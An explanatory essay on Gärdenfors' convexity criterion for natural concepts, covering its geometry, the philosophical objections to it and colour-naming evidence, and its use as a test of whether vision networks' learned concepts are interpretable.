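# Gärdenfors' convexity criterion as a test of whether a vision network's concepts are interpretable

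## Concepts as regions: the criterion and the terms it needs

Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist and philosopher at Lund University, proposed the convexity criterion to distinguish ordinary concepts, such as "red" or "apple", from arbitrary groupings. He pictures a concept as a region in a space where similar things lie close together, and suggests that an ordinary concept fills a convex region, meaning that anything between two instances is also an instance. For example, tomato red and brick red are both red, and so is every shade between them. "Green or orange" does not form a convex region, because yellow lies between green and orange.

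Gärdenfors developed the idea for human perception and language, and researchers have more recently applied it to vision networks, the artificial neural networks that process images. Such a network learns from examples, and training leaves it with its own groupings, represented as patterns of numbers that nobody chose. Some of these groupings match human concepts, but others may match nothing a person could name. If convexity marks the concepts that people learn easily, measuring it inside a network might show which groupings people can understand. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark made the first measurements of this kind in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023). The work later appeared in *Nature Communications*, as Jensen (2025) reported in *Peeking inside AI brains*.

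Whether a region is convex depends on which points lie between which, and that depends on the space. So the space comes first.

### Quality dimensions, domains and distance

A quality dimension is one respect in which people can compare things, such as hue, brightness, length or temperature. Each dimension has its own geometry. In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) gives weight as the simplest case, a half-line that starts at zero because weight can't be negative. Hue forms a circle. Some "dimensions" only sort things into classes, like the family tree of animal species, but even these have a rudimentary distance. The distance between two species is the length of the path between them on the tree, so rats are closer to whales than whales are to fish.

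Psychologists call dimensions integral when we can't perceive one without the others. For example, we always see a hue at some brightness and some saturation (the strength of a colour, from grey to vivid). Colour and size are separable, because we can judge a ball's size without specifying its colour. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all others. Colour is a domain with three dimensions, and size is a domain with one if it is treated as a single number.

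Shape is much harder to describe as a domain. Gärdenfors illustrates how it might be done with a scheme from the vision researchers David Marr and Keith Nishihara, who modeled animal bodies as connected cylinders. Each cylinder has a length and a width. Attaching one cylinder to another takes four more numbers, two for the angle and two for the position, so a trunk with one limb takes eight numbers. A whole animal takes more, but it is still a point in a space with a small number of axes. Gärdenfors offers this only as an illustration and admits that how people perceive shape is poorly understood. That gap matters for vision networks because the appearance of an object such as an apple depends largely on its shape.

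A conceptual space consists of one or more domains plus a measure of distance. Objects are points in it, and the closer two points are, the more similar the objects. Orange lies nearer to yellow than to blue. To find such a space, psychologists collect judgements of how similar various stimuli are and then apply multi-dimensional scaling, a standard technique that places the stimuli in a space so that the distances reproduce the judgements. The usual measures of distance belong to one family, which Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, writes in its general form. For two points a and b in n dimensions:

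d(a, b) = (|a₁ − b₁|^p + |a₂ − b₂|^p + … + |aₙ − bₙ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. With p = 1 it is Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences on each dimension. Two objects that differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on another are 5 apart by the Euclidean measure and 7 apart by the Manhattan one. Psychologists usually pair Euclidean distance with integral dimensions and Manhattan distance with separable ones. Gärdenfors points out in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* (2019) that this pairing is partly a matter of definition, because psychologists use a good Euclidean fit as one of the criteria for calling dimensions integral.

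In the 2004 paper, Gärdenfors says that some dimensions, such as those of colour and ordinary space, are innate or develop very early. Children learn others, and until about the age of five they confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass. Scientists introduce still others, as Newton did when he separated mass from weight. The dimensions cannot be read directly from physics or physiology. In human colour vision, for example, the signals from the eye's receptors form a cube-shaped space, while colour as people experience it forms a double cone, and neither directly copies the light spectrum (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 2016, *Spaces in the Brain*). The same set of colours can therefore have different shapes in the two spaces, so we can only say whether a concept is convex once we have specified the space.

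### Betweenness and three kinds of region

In a space with a distance measure, a point b lies between a and c if going from a to c through b adds no distance. Gärdenfors and Williams write this condition in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* as d(a, c) = d(a, b) + d(b, c).

Whether a region is convex depends on how distance is measured, because the measure determines which points lie between two others. If a is at (0, 0) and c is at (3, 4), the point (3, 0) is 3 units from a and 4 from c, so the path through it is 7 units long. The Euclidean distance from a to c is 5, so (3, 0) is not between them; only points on the straight segment from a to c are. The Manhattan distance is 7, so (3, 0) does count as between them, as does every other point of the rectangle that has a and c at opposite corners. A round disc is convex under the Euclidean measure but not under the Manhattan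 measure, because some rectangles with opposite corners in the disc extend beyond its edge.

Gärdenfors and Williams note that polar coordinates (an angle and a distance from the centre) suit human colour perception best. When hue is the angle, the path between neighbouring vivid colours follows the circle, whereas a straight line would pass through the duller shades inside it.

Once betweenness is fixed, one can rank regions by how orderly they are. A region is connected if one can travel from any point in it to any other along a continuous path without leaving it. A region is star-shaped if it has a centre such that every point between the centre and any member is also in the region. And a region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members. Another way to put convexity is that every member can serve as the centre of the star. In the ordinary Euclidean plane, each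 condition is stricter than the one before:

| Figure in the plane | Connected | Star-shaped | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate discs | no | no | no |
| A ring | yes | no: from any point, the hole hides part of the ring | no |
| A plus sign | yes | yes, from its middle | no: the line between the tips of two neighbouring arms leaves the figure |
| A filled disc | yes | yes | yes |

Much of the philosophical dispute is about the difference between the last two rows. Hernández-Conde holds that what psychologists know about prototypes, the most typical instances of concepts, supports star-shaped regions and nothing stronger.

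On a single dimension such as length, all of these conditions are equivalent and require only that the region has no gaps. "Long" covers everything above some vague threshold, so it is a convex region even though it has no upper limit and no most typical member. Convexity is therefore a weak requirement on one dimension, but it becomes stronger as dimensions are added, which matters when the space has hundreds.

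If two regions are convex, their overlap is convex too, so combining convex concepts with "and" ("red and round") produces another convex concept. Combining them with "or" may not, and "green or orange" is a standard example of a combination that isn't convex. In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, Gärdenfors (2024) predicts from this that no human language has a single word for the colours that English speakers would describe as green or orange.

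### Criterion P and Criterion C

Gärdenfors states the idea separately for properties and for full concepts. Criterion P covers properties, which adjectives typically express, and defines a natural property as a convex region of a single domain. "Red" is a region of the colour domain, "long" of the length dimension, and "round" of the shape domain. A single adjective for "long and hot" should not exist, since it would span two domains.

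Douven and Gärdenfors, in *What Are Natural Concepts?*, describe a natural concept as one that figures, or could plausibly figure, in human thinking. In practice, this means a concept that people readily learn, use and share. "Natural" here doesn't contrast with "cultural", so a concept about cars can be natural. Any region drawn in a conceptual space marks off a set of possible objects, but most such sets are of no use to anyone.

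Criterion C deals with concepts like "apple" or "dog", which nouns typically express and which draw on several domains. A natural concept consists of convex regions in a number of domains, together with a weight for each domain and information about how the regions correlate. The concept "apple" includes regions of shape, size, colour and taste. Children who meet dogs learn about their shape, size, sound, smell, colour and texture, and also about how dogs typically behave and what roles they play in human society.

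The weights measure how much each domain counts when people judge similarity. A dog's shape counts for more than its smell. Weights also shift with context. Gärdenfors gives the example of "roe" and "caviar", which both denote fish eggs, but "roe" emphasizes the biology and "caviar" the food. Changing the weights stretches some axes relative to others. Under Euclidean distance, this keeps straight lines straight, so it changes the distances between objects but not whether a given region is convex.

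Correlations are a harder problem. Suppose apples are between 5 and 9 centimetres across and, for simplicity, are spheres with a density of 0.8 grams per cubic centimetre. Their weight grows with the cube of the diameter, from about 50 grams for the smallest to about 300 for the largest. The point halfway between these two is an apple 7 centimetres across that weighs about 180 grams, but apples of that size weigh only about 145. Sizes and weights each form an unbroken interval, but the combinations that occur lie along a curve, which is not convex. Criterion C, as Gärdenfors formulates it, requires a convex region in each domain. It does not specify the shape of the combined region given the correlations.

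Gärdenfors' 2004 paper uses the label "Criterion P" for a broader, less careful statement: "A natural concept is a convex region of a conceptual space." This version treats "red" and "apple" alike and requires the whole region to be convex in the whole space. It is also closest to what researchers test in networks, where a class such as "dog" gets one region in one large space and nobody has sorted the axes into domains. A network could fail this version on "apple", for the reason just given, even if the concept's region were convex in every domain.

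The convexity criterion applies to the class of apple shapes, not to the outline of a single apple. Gärdenfors made this point in his 2019 reply to Hernández-Conde, who had offered the apple as a counterexample because its outline has a dent at the stalk and so is not convex. If apples A and B have different shapes, any shape between those two should also be the shape of an apple, dent included. Gärdenfors is right about what the criterion claims, but he acknowledges that nobody can test this prediction directly until someone has specified the structure of the shape domain, because until then "a shape between A and B" has no definite meaning.

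Gärdenfors proposes convexity as a necessary condition for a natural concept and says that it may not be sufficient. For example, a tiny ball around one shade of teal in colour space is convex, but speakers don't need a word for it. The whole colour space is convex too. So if the criterion is correct, it rules out non-convex regions as natural concepts but doesn't establish that a convex region is one.

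### What the criterion excludes: "grue"

Gärdenfors' favourite example of an excluded concept comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who introduced it in the 1950s in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast*. A thing is "grue" if it is green and people examine it before some future date t, or if it is blue and they do not examine it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses disagree about emeralds that people first examine after t, and everyone expects those to be green.

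The puzzle is to explain why. Goodman argued that "grue" looks like an artificial compound with a date in its definition only because we start with "green" and "blue". His partner word "bleen" applies to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise", so "green" would then have a date in its definition. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary.

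Geometry distinguishes green from grue. In the ordinary colour domain, "green" is a region but "grue" is not, because whether a shade is grue depends on the date. If we add time as an axis, green fills the same patch of colour space at every moment, so its region is convex if the patch is. Grue fills the green patch up to t and the blue patch afterwards. A green emerald first examined one year before t and a blue sapphire first examined nine years after t are both grue. The point a fifth of the way from the emerald to the sapphire is dated one year after t, and its colour is still a slightly bluish green. Green things first examined after t are not grue, so this point lies outside the region even though it is between two members, and grue fails the convexity criterion.

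This works only if the axes are fixed beforehand. A speaker raised on "grue" could propose a space with a grue-bleen axis in place of the green-blue one, and in that space grue would be a convex region while green would be split into two. Gärdenfors rules this out by taking the quality dimensions to be independent of language. They reflect how people and other animals perceive similarity, which experimenters can measure without asking anyone to define a word. He draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that some such spacing of qualities must be innate, or nobody could learn anything from experience. The criterion therefore depends on a space that already reflects human similarity judgements, and it picks out the convex regions in that space. Whether it also picks out sensible regions in a space with a different origin, such as the training of a vision network, is an open question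 that experiments have to answer.

### From conceptual spaces to vision networks

A vision network turns an image into numbers through a series of stages called layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and passes on a single number, its activation. Many networks use a rule called ReLU, which sets the activation to the sum if the sum is positive and to zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights over many images until the network does well at some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or filling in a hidden part of it.

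The activations of all the neurons in a layer for a given image form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. This is the layer's activation space. Tětková and colleagues studied an image network called data2vec-base, which produces 768 numbers at each of thirteen stages (the initial encoding of the image and then twelve layers). They used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 50 for each of 1,000 classes. Each photograph is a point in each of the thirteen activation spaces, and the points of one class may be scattered in an early space and close together in a late one. Neuroscientists treat brain activity in the same way. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, a study of the brain's visual areas, treats each image as a point in the space of brain activity and defines a visual concept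 as the set of points for all images that share some attribute. This definition by itself doesn't distinguish photographs that contain a dog from photographs taken on a Tuesday, since both sets share an attribute.

Testing whether a concept's region is convex also requires knowing which points belong to the concept. Data labels come from the people who assembled the photographs, while model labels come from the network itself or from a simple classifier that researchers attach to it. If the network classifies a photograph of a wolf as a husky, the data label is "wolf" and the model label is "husky". A class's decision region is the set of all points that get its model label. Tětková and colleagues chose model labels for their 2023 study because these bear directly on how the network sorts images. Model labels can also be given to points that people can't label. A point halfway between two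 photographs in activation space is usually not the activation of any photograph anyone has taken, but researchers can feed it into the remaining layers and see which class comes out.

An activation space resembles a conceptual space, but its axes are neurons rather than qualities like hue and size, and a single neuron need not stand for any quality a person could name. Balkenius and Gärdenfors describe the same gap in brains between psychological spaces, which come from similarity judgements, and neural spaces, which have many more dimensions. They suggest that psychological spaces emerge from neural spaces through a reduction of dimensions that preserves similarity. Their clearest example is the motor cortex, where each neuron responds most strongly before movements in one preferred direction. Adding up the preferred directions, each weighted by how strongly its neuron responds, gives the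 direction of the coming movement, so many neurons jointly encode a quantity with only a few dimensions. They concede, though, that the neural code for most psychological spaces is unknown.

Tětková and colleagues prove that Euclidean convexity is preserved by affine transformations, which rotate, stretch, shear or shift a space and keep straight lines straight. This helps explain why a concept that is convex in a space of qualities, such as colour space, can also be convex in a network's activation space. If hue, saturation and brightness were each a weighted sum of neuron activations (they may well not be), moving in a straight line through activation space would mean moving in a straight line through colour space, or staying at one point in it. Because red is convex in colour space, every point between two red points in activation space would also be red, so red would be convex there too.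 Its convexity could be tested without first finding the hue axis. The argument fails if the qualities depend nonlinearly on the activations, and hue is an awkward case from the start because it is circular.

Researchers outside the Danish group have also begun to use this correspondence. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision network DINO, decomposes the network's activations into convex regions and presents this as a way to put Gärdenfors' theory into practice.

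Knowing a network's concepts is useful in practice because a network can give correct answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a network might label photographs of apples correctly only because most of them show a fruit bowl. It would then fail on an apple hanging from a tree, and someone who knew that it had learned "fruit bowl" instead of "apple" could have predicted the failure. This is one reason why Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, regard comparing networks with human cognition as a step towards reliable systems. There is evidence that the two differ. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports, from human similarity judgements at several levels of abstraction, that a broad class of vision networks fails to capture how human concepts nest inside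 one another.

### Three requirements for a usable test

Convexity can test whether a network's concepts are interpretable only if it can be computed on a real network. The definition covers every point between every pair of members. A class of 50 photographs has 1,225 pairs, with infinitely many points between each pair, in a space of 768 dimensions. Any measurement therefore has to sample, and it gives a degree of convexity rather than a yes or no. The need to compute convexity also rules out versions of the criterion that depend on structure nobody has, such as a finished map of the shape domain.

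The test must also be able to fail. Gärdenfors insists on this for the original theory, where convexity is a prediction about human concepts and would have no empirical content if it were bound to hold. At the last layer, a typical network classifier computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the largest. The points where a given class's sum is the largest always form a convex region, whatever the class is and however badly the network has learned it. A classifier trained to recognize photographs taken on a Tuesday would have a convex decision region for "Tuesday" at that layer too. A perfect score there is a result of the classifier's design and gives no information about the concept.

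The verdict must also agree with independent evidence that people understand the concept, meaning evidence that does not itself rest on convexity. Gärdenfors made his claim about spaces that come from human similarity judgements. An activation space comes from training, so convexity there needs a separate link to human understanding. People's judgements of which pictures resemble each other would qualify as independent evidence, and Dorszewski and colleagues have found a correlation between convexity and agreement with human behavioural data. More direct evidence would come from showing people images that a network has grouped together and checking whether they can recognise the concept, describe it, and predict how the network will respond to a new image. Those abilities make a concept interpretable, which is not quite the same as being natural in Gärdenfors' sense. For example, a person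 might quickly learn to spot "photograph with a watermark in the corner" and predict the network's behaviour from it, although no language has a word for it.

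## Why natural concepts should be convex, and the objections

Gärdenfors gives four reasons to expect natural concepts to be convex. Concepts have typical instances, convex regions are easier to learn and remember, colour words seem to name convex regions, and convexity helps speakers agree on what words mean. The philosopher Hernández-Conde argues that none of these reasons is conclusive. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure distance, which matters most for the argument from typical instances.

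### Prototypes

People find some members of a category more typical than others. Robins are better examples of birds than eagles are, and eagles are better examples than chickens. If the prototype of each concept is a point in conceptual space, a person can classify a thing by finding the nearest prototype and using its name. This divides the space into a Voronoi tessellation, and each prototype's region is called its Voronoi cell.

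Under Euclidean distance, every Voronoi cell is convex. To see why, take two prototypes P and Q. A point x is at least as close to P as to Q when

|x − P|² ≤ |x − Q|²

Multiplying out produces the term |x|² on both sides. It cancels, which leaves

2x·(Q − P) ≤ |Q|² − |P|²

(The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results.) The left side is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, and the right side is a fixed limit. If two points stay within the limit, so does every point on the straight line between them, because its sum is an average of theirs. The points closer to P than to Q therefore form a convex region with a flat boundary. For example, if P is at (0, 0) and Q is at (3, 0), the condition becomes 6x₁ ≤ 9, where x₁ is the first coordinate, and the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1.5. With more prototypes, the cell of P is the overlap of such regions, one for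 each other prototype, and an overlap of convex regions is convex.

Balkenius and Gärdenfors hold that someone who accepts prototypes should expect convex regions. They also hold the converse, since some points in a convex region are more central than others.

Hernández-Conde replies that star-shaped regions would do just as well. Typicality can fall off with distance from the middle of a plus sign as easily as from the middle of a disc. He also proves that, in general, the nearest-prototype rule guarantees only that regions are star-shaped. Let O be an object whose nearest prototype is P, let X be a point between O and P, and let Q be any other prototype. Going from O to Q by way of X can't be shorter than going directly, so d(X, Q) ≥ d(O, Q) − d(O, X). Since O is closer to P than to Q, the right-hand side is greater than d(O, P) − d(O, X), which equals d(X, P). So X is closer to P than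 to Q and belongs to the same concept as O. This proof doesn't show that the points between two ordinary instances belong to the concept, because it covers only the points between an instance and its prototype.

Gärdenfors agrees that a consistent prototype theorist should expect only star-shaped regions, and he proposes convexity as a stronger hypothesis. He also denies that his theory depends on Voronoi tessellations. Concepts such as "long" have no prototypes, and a space can divide into convex regions that no set of prototypes would produce. One example is a square divided into a top half and two bottom quarters. Each bottom prototype would have to be the mirror image of the top one across the same line, so both bottom prototypes would be the same point.

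### Other distance rules

The proof that Voronoi cells are convex relies on |x|² cancelling, which may not happen with other distance rules. Suppose one prototype is at (0, 0) and another at (12, 4), and distance is city-block (Manhattan). The point (7, 0) is 7 units from the first prototype and 9 from the second, and (3, 8) is 11 from the first and 13 from the second, so both belong to the first concept. The point halfway between them, (5, 4), is 9 from the first prototype and 7 from the second, so it belongs to the other concept. The first cell is not convex because its boundary bends, running straight up, slanting to the left and then running straight up again. The cell also fails to be convex if betweenness is measured by the city-block rule, because (7, 8) then lies between the two members but is 15 units from the first prototype and 9 from the second. Voronoi tessellations always give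 convex regions only in the ordinary Euclidean case, although Balkenius and Gärdenfors write that they always do.

City-block distance causes another difficulty. The only regions of the plane that are convex by its rule of betweenness are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes (or, in the extreme case, single lines and points). Suppose we describe children by age and height, two dimensions that people can judge separately. Older children tend to be taller, so the region for "child" should slope upwards. But a convex region would have to be a rectangle, so it would include the combination of the youngest age and the greatest height.

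Hernández-Conde doubts that the Euclidean rule is exactly right even for integral dimensions, where psychologists normally use it. He cites a 1972 experiment by Handel and Imai in which the best-fitting value of p was 1.7, between the city-block value of 1 and the Euclidean value of 2. The cells he plots for four prototypes at p = 1.7 are not convex. This is a stronger objection to requiring strict convexity than to requiring approximate convexity, because boundaries bend much less at p = 1.7 than at p = 1.

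Hernández-Conde's other example keeps Euclidean distance but weights the prototypes. If an animal resembles both a dog and a fox, someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but hardly any foxes may be more likely to call it a dog. He models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples of that category the person has seen. The factor is 2 after one example and approaches 1 as examples accumulate.

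Put the dog prototype A at (0, 0), with a factor of 1, and the fox prototype B at (3, 0), with a factor of 2. An animal at (x, y) counts as a fox when twice its distance to B is no more than its distance to A. Squaring both sides gives

4[(x − 3)² + y²] ≤ x² + y²

which simplifies to

(x − 4)² + y² ≤ 4

So the fox region is a disc of radius 2 around (4, 0), and everything outside it is "dog". The dog region is not convex, because it contains (4, 3) and (4, −3) but not their midpoint, (4, 0), which is in the fox region.

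The dog region isn't star-shaped either. An animal at (7, 0) is 7 units from the dog prototype and 4 from the fox prototype, which counts as 8, so it is a dog. But the straight line from it to the dog prototype passes through the fox disc. No other centre works, because the disc blocks the straight line from any point in the dog region to some other part of the region. Hernández-Conde notes that weighted regions can have holes or fall into separate pieces, so this kind of weighting also undermines the weaker condition he suggests as a replacement for convexity.

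These weights differ from the weights on dimensions in Criterion C. Stretching an axis leaves flat boundaries flat. Multiplying the distance to one prototype bends them, because |x|² then has a coefficient of 4 on one side of the boundary equation and 1 on the other, so it doesn't cancel. Adding a constant to a squared distance would only shift the boundary, since |x|² would still cancel. A preference for familiar concepts is therefore compatible with convexity if it is modeled as an added constant. Gärdenfors replies that he knows of no psychological data supporting the multiplied distances, and that which rule people follow is an empirical question. Hernández-Conde agrees that psychologists would have to test it.

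### Learning and memory

Gärdenfors also argues that convex concepts take less memory and processing and are easier to learn. He uses this to explain the psychologist Roger Shepard's 1987 suggestion that evolution would favour mental categories whose boundaries are not oddly shaped. A person who sorts by prototypes has to remember only where the prototypes are, so eleven colour words in a three-dimensional colour space take 33 numbers. Naming a new shade takes eleven comparisons, and a few examples are enough to place a prototype.

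Hernández-Conde accepts this as an argument for prototypes but not for convexity. The same 33 numbers also define the cells under city-block distance, and those cells may be non-convex. He asks for an independent reason why convex regions should be easier to handle than others.

Convexity lets a learner draw more conclusions from the same examples than star-shapedness does, provided that the concepts really are convex. Suppose a child knows that two shades are both "red". If the child can assume that concepts are convex, the child can infer that every shade between them is red too. If concepts are only star-shaped, that inference is guaranteed only when one of the two shades happens to be the centre. Balkenius and Gärdenfors similarly note that someone who has learned to reach three points on a table can make a good first attempt at other points by blending the three movements.

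Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik tested whether convex concepts are easier to learn by training simple neural networks to apply artificial systems of colour names. The networks learned the more convex systems more easily. *Ease of learning explains semantic universals*, the paper reporting this result, suggests that ease of learning is why real languages have such systems. But the networks' tendency to learn simple boundaries may come from their design, so the result is better evidence about what networks learn easily than about why people's colour words are convex.

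### Colour naming

The most extensive test of convexity in people uses the World Color Survey. Kay and Cook describe in *World Color Survey* how researchers collected colour names from an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. Each speaker saw 330 coloured chips one at a time, in random order, and named each with a basic colour term. The chips cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus black, white and eight greys.

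Jäger (2010), in *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets*, used these names to test Gärdenfors' hypothesis. Individual speakers' answers are very noisy, so he smoothed them first. He recorded how often speakers used each term for each chip, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most. Fifteen directions accounted for 91.6% of the variation. He rebuilt the answers from the main directions alone, then gave each chip the term with the highest value. None of these steps used the chips' positions in colour space, so they did not build in convexity by pulling neighbouring chips together.

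He placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distances are meant to match perceived differences, only after the smoothing. For each pair of terms in a speaker's system, he fitted the plane that best separated the chips of one from the chips of the other. The points on the correct side of all of a term's planes form a convex region, so he counted how many chips fell inside the region of their own term. The average was 93.7%, or about 309 of the 330 chips, according to his lecture slides, *The semantics of color terms* (2010). This average depended little on how many directions he kept in the smoothing.

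This is strong evidence that simple, flat boundaries describe colour names well, but weaker evidence about what lies between two members of a category. Apart from the greys, the chips lie on the surface of the colour solid, the irregular body formed by all the colours people can see. Most points between two chips are duller colours inside the solid, which nobody in the survey named. CIELAB is also only an approximation of perceived colour. When observers chose the midpoint between two colours, their choices differed significantly from the CIELAB midpoints, so a straight line in that space isn't quite the path people see between two colours.

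A more serious problem is that convexity may not single out real colour systems. Researchers test this by shifting all the boundaries in a real language's colour map by the same amount along the hue circle. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, made 39 shifted versions of each of the survey's languages. They scored each category by dividing its number of chips by the number in the smallest convex region containing it, then averaged the scores across each language's categories. The real languages scored highly, but so did the shifted versions. Only 13% of the real systems were more convex than all of their shifted versions.

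This may be partly because the score is more lenient than Jäger's planes. If four chips sit at the north, south, east and west of a circle, with one term for north and south and another for east and west, both terms get a perfect score, because the line between each pair contains no other chip. Yet the two lines cross in the middle, so no straight boundary can separate the terms. Chips on the surface of a solid are in a similar position. Imel and Zaslavsky acknowledge that a perfect score shows only that a set of names is consistent with convexity. Even with a stricter score, convexity would limit the shape of "red" without determining where red should begin and end, because a compact patch of colours usually stays compact when shifted slightly around the solid.

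An older proposal, from a 2007 study by Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal, does address where the boundaries go. They scored systems of colour names by how similar colours are within categories and how dissimilar they are across categories, and argued that universal colour categories result from dividing the space as well as possible by this standard. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, point out that the study covered only systems of up to six categories, whereas most industrialized societies have eleven. When they applied the standard to larger systems, the results were mixed for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory for eleven. They suggest that other considerations begin to matter as colour vocabularies grow.

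Hernández-Conde's own objection to the colour evidence is that colour, taste and vowel sounds are all perceptual, and concepts in other domains may not behave the same way. Gärdenfors accepts this. Imel and Zaslavsky mention an experiment with drawings of containers in which the typical examples of a category mostly formed convex regions, but the case for convexity rests largely on colour.

### Agreement between speakers

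Two people's conceptual spaces can differ, so they need some way to agree on what a word means. Warglien and Gärdenfors, in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds* (2013), describe communication as a mapping between the two spaces. For example, a speaker uses a word for a shade of colour, and the hearer connects the word with a shade in their own space. The hearer's response then leads the speaker back to a shade in the speaker's space. If this is the shade the speaker started with, it is a fixpoint of the exchange. The meaning of the word is the set of such fixpoints. If the exchange doesn't reach one, the speakers have a reason to adjust their own meanings or their guesses about each other's, as Mapping Ignorance's *Meaning and the meeting of minds* (2013) explains.

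Convexity matters here because of a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. It says that when a continuous mapping sends a convex region into itself, at least one point stays where it is, provided the region is bounded and includes its edge. A continuous mapping is one that sends nearby points to nearby points. Rotating a disc by 90 degrees, for example, leaves its centre in place, but rotating a ring by 90 degrees moves every point, because the centre is in the hole and isn't part of the ring. Gärdenfors concludes from the theorem that a meeting of minds exists whenever the mappings between speakers are continuous and convex.

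The theorem is not enough to support the argument, for two reasons. First, it also holds for any region that can be continuously stretched or squeezed into a disc or a solid ball, including nonconvex ones such as a filled plus sign. So convexity is sufficient for a meeting of minds but not necessary. Second, the speakers may not find a fixpoint even though one exists. If each round trip turns the disc by 90 degrees, speakers who start away from the centre go round it forever.

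Gärdenfors has also drawn on a model of how conventions evolve, from Jäger's *Convex Meanings and Evolutionary Stability*. In this model, a sender sees a point in a Euclidean space and chooses one of a few signals. The receiver guesses the point from the signal, and both gain more the closer the guess is. The sender does best by choosing the signal whose usual interpretation is nearest to the point, as in the nearest-prototype rule. The stable outcomes are therefore Voronoi tessellations, whose cells are convex.

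The game also shows how a language might favour particular boundaries. In one version, players nearly always talk about four colours. Blue and green are the most similar pair, followed by red and yellow. With two signals, the only stable division is red and yellow against green and blue. With three, there are two stable divisions, but one is more durable. In a simulation of 20,000 generations, the players spent 18,847 with separate signals for red and yellow and a shared one for green and blue, and 1,054 with a shared signal for red and yellow instead.

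Hernández-Conde objects that Jäger assumes a Euclidean space, which guarantees convex meanings, so the model can't count as evidence that meanings are convex. The objection is correct, but the model does show that people could arrive at convex concepts without having any prototypes beforehand, just by trying to understand each other.

Gärdenfors later suggested that convexity helps make communication efficient. Imel and Zaslavsky define efficiency as a balance between keeping a vocabulary simple and letting listeners recover what speakers mean. They found that 93% of the real colour systems are more efficient than all their shifted versions, while 13% are more convex than all of them. Convexity doesn't ensure efficiency. The researchers generated 971,525 perfectly convex ways of naming the survey's chips with three to seventeen terms, and many were highly inefficient. They also prove that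 for any convex system there is an environment in which its words convey nothing. For example, a word for "blue" is useless to people who only ever discuss shades of blue.

They also prove that an efficient system need not be convex. Suppose people need to tell each other whether to go straight, which covers forward and backward, or to turn, which covers left and right. Neither concept is convex on a line of angles, but this division can be the most efficient one. The result is less damaging to Gärdenfors than it looks, because the line of angles is not the conceptual space in this case. Distance in a conceptual space stands for dissimilarity, and their construction gives opposite directions exactly the same mental representation. Forward and backward would therefore be a single point in the conceptual space, and "straight" would be a convex region around it.

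Imel and Zaslavsky find that the most efficient colour-naming systems are convex, with occasional exceptions. Skinner, in a thesis on the same question, goes further and calls convexity an essential feature of efficient colour naming. If efficiency produces convexity, then efficiency explains why colour words are convex, and convexity need not be a principle in its own right.

### Apples and swans

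Hernández-Conde also looks for concepts that break the criterion. The criterion applies to the class of apple shapes, so the non-convex outline of a single apple doesn't break it. He models the outline as an epicycloid, the curve that a point on a small circle traces as the circle rolls around a larger one. Gärdenfors replies that these outlines then differ only in the radius of the rolling circle. The apple shapes therefore form an interval on a single dimension, and an interval is convex.

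This works for a family of shapes that an equation has already arranged in order, but it doesn't help tell apples from pears, which requires a space that contains both. Hernández-Conde points out that neither of the schemes Gärdenfors has used can provide such a space. One represents rectangles by their corners, and the other builds animals out of cylinders.

Colour raises a different problem, because apples can be red or green, and "red or green" isn't a convex region. Swans are white or black, and Hernández-Conde argues that their colours don't even form a connected region, because every path from white to black passes through colours that swans don't have.

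Gärdenfors answers that colour doesn't determine what counts as a swan. Shape is probably the most characteristic domain. If someone discovered a yellow bird that was like a swan in every other way, people would call it a swan. Something like this happened when European explorers saw the black swans of Australia. The colour region for "swan" is therefore the whole colour domain, which is convex.

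This is plausible for swans, but a defender could rescue almost any concept in the same way, by saying that any domain where its instances form a non-convex region doesn't matter. To prevent this, we need to decide which domains matter before looking at the shape of the regions. It is also harder to say that colour doesn't matter for apples, because Gärdenfors includes colour among the domains of "apple". A better defence, which we can check by looking at apples, is that many are yellow or orange, so the colours between green and red may not be missing.

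### A prediction that could fail

Gärdenfors' general reply is that Hernández-Conde has misread what kind of claim convexity is. Most of the objections, he says, argue that convexity lacks support because it implies something else that might be false. This would be a good argument against someone who held that concepts must be convex, but Gärdenfors says that he presents convexity as a testable prediction, and that most of the theory's empirical content comes from it. He welcomes a long list of ways in which it might fail, and notes that the list contains no case in which it has failed.

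The reply answers the charge that convexity is unproved, but it also means that the arguments from prototypes, economy and communication only give reasons why concepts might be convex. Only measurements can show that they are, and the best measurements come from colour. Most nouns for visible objects depend on shape, and Gärdenfors admits that convexity cannot be tested for shape until someone maps its domain. Convexity can therefore be tested at present for "red", but much less well for "apple" or "dog".

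Imel and Zaslavsky have since proposed cases where natural concepts may actually fail to be convex. Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, uses the same terms for grandparents and grandchildren. On a family tree, a person's parents and children lie between the two, but the terms don't cover them. Some languages also separate fish from all other animals, so land mammals and sea mammals share a category even though fish seem to lie between them.

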